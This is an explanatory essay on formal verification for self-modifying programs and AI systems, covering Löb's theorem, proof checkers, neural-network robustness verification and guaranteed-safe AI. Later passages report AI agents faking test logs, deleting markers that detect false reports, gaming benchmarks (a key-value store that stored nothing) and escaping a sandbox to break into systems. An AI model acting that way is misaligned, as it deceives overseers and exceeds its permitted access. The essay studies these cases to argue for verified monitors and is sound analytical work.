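*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens agents' self-knowledge instead of their arithmetic. Its agents know only true things, but they do not always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem does not follow in its logic. This may describe people well, but it is less helpful for a program that reasons in T and can read its own code, because T can verify any proof in T.

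### Proving consistency one proof at a time

In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), the logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency after all. Logicians normally express consistency as a single sentence, "for every n, proof number n does not end in a contradiction". Artemov argues that this distorts the original idea, which is an endless list of claims that proof 1 does not end in a contradiction, proof 2 does not, and so on.

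*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines a proof of such a list as a pair:

- a selector, which is a program that takes n and produces a proof in PA of the nth claim
- a verifier, which is a proof in PA that the selector always does this

PA has such a pair for its own consistency. This does not contradict Gödel, because the single sentence remains unprovable.

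But the definition is too easy to satisfy for the result to be reassuring. Given n, a simple selector checks whether proof n ends in a contradiction. If it doesn't, the record of the check is a proof of the nth claim. If it does, anything follows from the contradiction, so the selector adds the nth claim as the last line of proof n. PA can prove that this selector always works. The selector would also work if PA were inconsistent, so its existence is no evidence that PA is consistent.

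*Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) states the limit precisely, using a result it credits to Ignjatović. A theory T has a selector proof that another theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, so is W". T proves this trivially when W is T. The paper calls the result "a firm upper limit on Artemov's program", though it says selector proofs could be useful for comparing theories. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), a later statement of Artemov's approach, acknowledges that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA.

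A selector would let program A check each of B's proofs after B had found it. It would not let A prove in advance that B's actions will be safe, but checking proofs as they arrive is often sufficient.

### A checker that stays the same

Engineers can avoid the obstacle by not requiring A to prove that B's conclusions are true. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. In the bakery, B could search for proofs by any method, but a fixed checker would examine each proof before B could act on it. A would only have to prove that B cannot alter or bypass the checker, which is an ordinary fact about B's code.

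The people who install the checker still have to trust T, for the same reasons mathematicians trust their axioms. But they make this assumption only once, and it does not get weaker however many successors follow. The gate will reject some good successors, as Moser and colleagues proved of every sound gate that always gives an answer.

The checker can even change, as long as the new one cannot prove theorems that the original could not. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis described in his 2009 dissertation, starts with a simple proof checker. A user can replace it with one that accepts bigger proof steps, after using the current checker to prove that every theorem the new one accepts also has a proof in the original system. Davis replaced the checker several times this way.

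Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the proof establishes only that if the new checker accepts P, then T proves P. It does not establish that P is true. But anyone who trusts T has just as much reason to trust the new checker. Program A could use the same standard and accept B after proving that B acts only on what T proves to be safe. A could already prove this, since it is step 1 of the argument about B. But A would no longer be proving B safe by A's original standard, so people would have to decide that the new standard is good enough.

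Myreen and Davis later proved in HOL4, another proof assistant, that Milawa accepts only true statements. Their proof covers the machine code that runs Milawa, and assumes that HOL4 and a description of the processor are correct.

Other verified checkers need a further assumption where Gödel's second theorem requires one:

- **HOL Light.** In 2006 John Harrison used this proof assistant to prove that its own logic is consistent without the axiom that an infinite set exists. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that a much larger set exists.
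- **Candle.** This verified version of HOL Light, from 2022, runs on CakeML. Its developers proved that it prints only theorems of HOL Light's logic. To show that these theorems are true, they assume a set theory stronger than that logic.
- **MetaCoq.** This project verified a checker for most of Rocq's language in Rocq itself. The proof assumes that every calculation in the language eventually ends. This would imply that Rocq's logic is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove it.

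The proof of Lean's con-leche relies on a similar assumption. Lean4lean, an earlier checker written in Lean, did not yet have a complete proof of this kind.

The proofs about these checkers are good evidence that the checkers are free of programming mistakes, which caused the known kernel bugs. They do not show that the axioms are consistent, since someone who doubts the axioms will also doubt the assumption the proofs rely on. But the reasons for believing the axioms do not depend on which program does the checking, so a new successor gives no new reason to doubt them.

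### When the checker has to get stronger

A fixed checker is enough if people can state precisely what every successor must do or avoid, if T is strong enough to prove it, and if no successor can act without going through the checker. These conditions are realistic for properties like "x never falls below zero", but not for "B makes good decisions", because nobody has stated precisely what that means.

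A fixed checker also limits what self-improvement can achieve. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes finding acceptable solutions more often from getting solutions to new kinds of task accepted. If the checker and its theory T stay fixed, later versions of a program may find proofs much faster, but the checker will never accept a statement that T does not prove.

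Suppose B needs a stronger theory, such as ZFC with inaccessible cardinals, and the current checker uses ZFC. Milawa's method would not work, because the new checker would accept statements that ZFC does not prove. ZFC also cannot prove the stronger theory consistent, because that would prove ZFC itself consistent. So someone has to use reasons from outside ZFC to decide whether to accept the new axiom.

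Designers could try to automate this decision with a rule for adding axioms, such as one that lets the checker add "the current theory is consistent" whenever it needs to. If T is true, this rule never adds a false axiom. But a computer could list all the axioms that the rule would ever add, and together with T they form another fixed theory. Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to that theory too, so the system still could not prove that everything it will ever accept is true.

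If a faulty checker accepts some invalid proofs, its approval of a replacement is weak evidence that the replacement is correct, since the proof about the replacement might be one of them. A separate checker can examine that proof, just as Lean users check proofs with several kernels. The repaired checker usually has the same axioms as the old one, so the people who approve it only have to judge whether a program follows known rules, whereas approving a stronger theory means judging whether the rules themselves are right.

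## Verifying trained AI systems that change themselves

People who want to verify a trained AI system usually can't write down what they want to prove, so they get stuck before they reach the problem that program A had with program B. Both programs had the precise goal of keeping x from falling below zero, but A could not prove that B's reasoning was trustworthy.

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights set in training, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and repeats this through many layers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that networks, like programs, follow a precise sequence of instructions, so formal methods can apply to them in principle. An ordinary network also always stops and has only finitely many possible inputs, so neither Rice's theorem nor Gödel's rules out proving things about it.

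The first obstacle is the specification, because people train networks mostly for tasks they cannot specify. If someone could define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat, a programmer could code the definition without training a network. The same is true of "give a helpful answer" and "do nothing unsafe", and people disagree more about what these mean than about what counts as a picture of a cat.

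The second obstacle is that training does not produce an explanation of why the network works that someone could turn into an invariant. Wolfram's accidental add-one machines also came without such an explanation.

### What a robustness proof covers

One property, robustness, avoids the first obstacle. Suppose a person has labeled a picture "cat". The network is robust at that picture if it answers "cat" for every picture that differs from the original by at most a small amount, ε, in each pixel. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls this the most widely studied property in the field. Nobody has to define "cat", because a person has already labeled the picture. But the proof covers only near-copies of that picture, so the network might still call the next photograph of the same cat a dog.

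A very small network shows how such a proof works. It has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x + y)

b = max(0, x − y)

The network's score is a + b − 3, and it answers "cat" if the score is above zero. For the picture x = 3, y = 0, the score is 3. Suppose each input may change by up to 1, so that x lies between 2 and 4 and y between −1 and 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes these ranges through the network:

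1. x + y lies between 1 and 5, so a does too.
2. x − y lies between 1 and 5, so b does too.
3. a + b lies between 2 and 10, so the score lies between −1 and 7.

The final range includes negative scores, so this method cannot prove that the answer stays "cat". It does not account for a connection between the neurons. For a to be 1, y must be −1, and for b to be 1, y must be 1, so a and b are never both 1.

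A better method, CROWN, tracks how each neuron depends on the original inputs. Here x + y and x − y are always positive, so a + b is (x + y) + (x − y), or 2x. That lies between 4 and 8, so the score lies between 1 and 5, and the answer is always "cat".

Verification gets harder when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative. Suppose t lies between −1 and 3, and a neuron computes max(0, t). This function bends at zero, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line is 0.75(t + 1), which is exact at both ends but gives 0.75 at t = 0, where the true value is 0. Such errors grow from layer to layer. When the bounds become too loose, a verifier can treat t < 0 and t ≥ 0 as separate cases, each without a bend. With enough splitting, it will always reach an answer, but k such neurons can require 2^k cases.

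Bounds on a network's output can become too loose to be useful as the network gets deeper. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided networks between two graphics chips and used plain intervals for part of the calculation. The resulting bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 6 in four-layer networks, but by 750 or more in a six-layer network. They were still sound, but bounds that wide prove almost nothing. Another way of dividing the work reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent without changing the bounds.

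### Why exact checking is hard

The 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex proved that exact checking of such networks is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof turns 3-SAT formulas into networks.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the condition "A or B or C", add a neuron that computes

max(0, 1 − A − B − C).

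It gives 1 if all three variables are false and 0 otherwise. (For "not A", put 1 − A in place of A.) The sum of these neurons is zero exactly when every condition is satisfied. The inputs could also be fractions, so for each variable the network computes

max(0, A) − max(0, 2A − 1),

which is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can always tell whether both sums can be zero at once can therefore solve 3-SAT.

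This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks do not normally contain logic puzzles. The organizers of the field's annual competition build networks that do, because they know in advance which puzzles have solutions and can use the networks to catch faulty verifiers. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 100 of the test problems are of this kind.

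### The largest networks so far

The leading tool in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Those results are less impressive than they sound because most of the networks are small. The largest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), and the competition included only 18 problems about it, some of which allow just one pixel to change. Another set of 200 problems concerns two vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as today's language models. Neither has more than 76,000 parameters, and they label only about 60 percent of their test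 pictures correctly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works on extending similar bounds to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, from 2020.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks then make more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way to classify small pictures even when every pixel changes by up to about 3 percent of its range. It labels 57 percent of the pictures correctly, but the verifier can prove for only 35 percent that the label stays correct under all such changes.

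The verifiers also contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-place tool gave 94 such answers. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the network rounds numbers when it runs, so a result very close to the boundary can change depending on the software that runs the network. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate checker can examine, as proof assistants already do.

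Verification is most useful where someone can state the requirement in measurable quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Engineers have specified ten properties that the advice should have. If such a network were retrained in use, a gate could check the properties again and keep the old weights if the check failed.

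This is much harder to do for language. One set of competition problems concerns a classifier that should recognize when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier proves that a small network gives the right label everywhere in a box around some rephrasings of the question. The proof doesn't cover the larger model, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box.

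### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with test scores. To show why such proofs are impractical, they give the example of an extra tool, which might help a programming agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

Their system starts with one programming agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary code that gives the model tools and instructions. The model's weights never change. Only the code around it does, in a repeated cycle:

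1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

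Keeping weaker agents was useful. The best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, at steps 4 and 56 of 80. A version that always built on the latest agent did worse, and so did one in which the original agent made all the changes.

On SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, the score rose from 20 to 50 percent. Among other things, the agents learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and to choose the best of several attempts. The best agent also did better than the original with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scored 19 percent and the improved agent 59.5 percent. This is good evidence that the improvement was real and not fitted to one model.

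But the score used to select the best agent tends to overstate its ability. An agent that can solve a third of all such tasks will often score several points above or below that on a sample of 50, and the top scorer has probably been lucky. On Polyglot, a second set of tasks, the best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7 percent on the full set. The original agent scored almost the same on both, 14.0 and 14.2 percent. The gain over the original agent was therefore about a third smaller on the full set.

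Some of the agents also cheated. Sakana AI, which took part in the work, reported that one agent faked a log showing that it had passed tests it never ran. The log then became part of the agent's own input, so it continued as if its changes had been tested. The researchers tried to use the system to fix this problem by scoring agents on how well they avoided it. In some cases an agent removed the markers that the scoring code used to detect false reports, although its instructions forbade this. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behavior, but a search for high scores can produce agents that exploit faults in the scoring even without malice.

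The agents could not change the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and every agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit.

### Successors with more freedom

Later systems differ mainly in how they evaluate a change and in how much they allow to change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, evaluates an agent by how well all its descendants perform, because an agent with a modest score may be good at producing better ones. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools in the middle of a task. In Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure that makes modifications can itself be modified.

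In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in controlled stages, as Zhang and colleagues explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. This helps because fixed tests become easy to exploit. But the proof about the bakery's gate depended on the gate staying the same. When the standard changes, a rising score no longer shows even that the system is improving by its original standard.

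None of these methods provides a guarantee. They estimate how good a change is from a sample of tasks, so the limits of testing apply to them. They can also allow drift, in which a time-limited score rises while true ability falls.

### A store that stored nothing

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe a case in which the missing requirement was very simple. They asked an agent to build a faster key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name (the key) and returns it on request. One version was six times faster than anything before it and passed every correctness test. Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a computer scientist's notes from a conference, explains that the benchmark produced each value from its key by a fixed calculation. The agent noticed this, stopped saving values, and repeated the calculation whenever the benchmark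 asked for one, so a customer who saved a phone number would have got back something else.

Krentsel and colleagues use the case to separate two problems that a machine-checked proof does not solve. First, people wanted the store to keep whatever its users save, but they did not write this in the requirements. Second, the test data was predictable, unlike real data, so the test environment did not match the real world.

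They say that few people would think to specify that a store must store things, and admit that they had not. Metadata's author strongly disagrees, because such obvious statements are among the first that people write in formal methods. The author is right about this example. The requirement fits in one sentence, "A request for a key returns the last value saved under it, whatever that value was", and nobody has proved that the agent's program meets it. The example is a good argument for writing specifications, but it is little help with "helpful", because nobody has stated precisely what that word requires.

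Even with a good specification, an agent can exploit whatever remains outside it. GenDB-V is a database system that AI agents wrote and formally verified, and its makers reported that it ran 22 to 61 times faster than two leading systems, Umbra and DuckDB. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) calculates that this is impossible by ordinary means. Reading the benchmark's data from memory takes about 280 milliseconds, and Umbra answers all the queries in 540 milliseconds, so a system that reads the data can't be even twice as fast as Umbra. GenDB-V had done most of the work in advance, with data structures designed for each query.

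In a mode without those structures, the agents had built in how the benchmark numbers its customers and orders, so the program could calculate where a record was instead of searching for it. The code checks this assumption about the data. The proof may therefore be valid and the answers right, but the speeds would mislead anyone with different data, because the agents did not have to prove anything about speed.

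### World model, specification, verifier

Some researchers want to restore guarantees for the most powerful systems. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro argued that people should rely on such systems only with machine-checkable proofs that they meet human requirements. AI would find the proofs and a simple program would check them, so people wouldn't need to trust the AI. They also hoped that AI tools could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tried this on networks far smaller than a language model, trained for 62 simple tasks such as adding binary numbers, and obtained working code for 32 of the tasks.

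David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a proved limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

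Suppose an AI controls the bakery's oven, and the specification is that the oven never gets hotter than 300 degrees. The world model is that the thermometer is wrong by at most 2 degrees, that a minute of heating adds at most 5, and that the oven never warms up with the heater off. Each minute the AI may ask for heat, and a small program grants the request only if the thermometer shows 293 or less. The true temperature is then at most 295, and after a minute of heating it is at most 300. If the program refuses, the oven gets no hotter. So an oven that starts at 300 degrees or less never gets hotter than 300.

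The proof didn't require examining the AI, so it would still hold if the AI rewrote itself every night, as long as the AI could not alter the small program or control the heater another way. But if someone installs a stronger heater that adds 8 degrees a minute, the oven can reach 303 degrees. The proof's logic is still valid, but it assumed a weaker heater.

### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

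Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that the threats people worry about most are much harder to model than a simple device such as an oven. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order will never produce anything harmful to people would require a model of what any DNA sequence might do in a human body, but biologists can simulate even simple cells only roughly and briefly. The proof would also require accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Someone would then have to keep inspecting the physical machine, since a proof cannot reveal that someone has replaced a part.

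Even a much simpler model can leave out something important. Metadata recounts the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's example of an American early-warning radar station in Greenland that reported a massive missile attack on October 5, 1960. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its own signal reflected from it. The designers had not allowed for this.

One reply is that a world model can be safe without being complete. The oven's model leaves out almost everything about the oven, but for safety it needs only limits that actual conditions never exceed. Engineers already use such margins in their calculations for bridges and elevators. This reply seems right where people know the limits and can test them. It does not help with the DNA machine, because nobody knows a simple limit that separates harmless sequences from dangerous ones. The makers could instead prove that the machine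 refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. That guarantee would be useful, but it would not cover pathogens missing from the list.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) treats harm as an uncertain quantity and argues that any written specification of it is incomplete, because the specification carries less information than the concept itself. Young also proposes measuring an AI's alignment by the share of the concept's information that its specification captures.

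A rule can lose information about which actions are harmful, however, and still prevent harm. Suppose an AI has four equally likely actions, one of which is harmful, and a cautious rule blocks that action and one harmless one. Knowing whether the rule blocks an action provides only about 0.31 of the 0.81 bits needed to determine whether it is harmful. By Young's measure, the rule captures 38 percent of the concept, yet it prevents all the harm. Young's objection is therefore stronger against specifications of everything an AI should do than against cautious rules about what it must not do. Young's own proposal is of the second kind, since it would set physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does.

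Krentsel and colleagues accept that proof can settle whether a program meets its written requirements in the environment described. They doubt that anyone can certify that the requirements and the description of the environment are complete in an open and changing world. They propose treating software from AI agents as possibly compromised, monitoring it in use, and revising the requirements whenever people reject what it does. Their proposal is compatible with Dalrymple's plan, but they do not expect to finish verification before the system goes into use.

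Of the three parts of that plan, the verifier had advanced the most by late 2026, as the AI-written proofs about compiled libraries show. World models were good for circuits, processors and simple machines, but poor for biology and human society. The specification had advanced the least, since better proof tools help people work out what a definition of harm implies but do not supply one.

### The AI, its code and its limits

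Verifying the behavior of a trained network is practical today for small networks with measurable requirements, such as the collision advisers. For a large language model, researchers lack both methods that can handle its size and a statement of what to prove.

Verifying the code that an AI writes is far more practical than verifying the AI, because the proof only has to cover the code. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents sped up the compression program lean-zip. Each time they changed the code, Lean rechecked the proof that decompressing a file gives back the original, and a benchmark measured the speed. A change that broke the proof could not be added until the proof worked again. In one test, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a version in Rust, though other libraries were still faster. A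 key-value store built this way could have been sped up by any method except discarding the data.

The same approach works for the software around an AI, and proof may be most useful there for systems that change themselves. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced false logs. Nobody can specify "honest", but a programmer can specify that the log records a passed test only if the test program ran and reported success. A small program that the agent cannot modify could write the log, and its correctness would not depend on how the agent had changed. Existing software of this kind needs such checking. Lorica reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude apply formal tools to the software that developers use to build agents with Claude. A few prompts led to 16 proposed fixes, including some for errors that appear only when events happen in an unexpected order.

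Such limits are useful only if agents cannot get around them. Krentsel and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into working systems to cheat. A verified sandbox would prevent escapes through errors in the verified code, but not through a connection someone had left open by mistake.

A sandbox that works perfectly can still let some harm through. Its makers can prove that an AI sends email only to the addresses on a list, but not that the emails are truthful, because their truth depends on what the words mean and on facts outside the computer.
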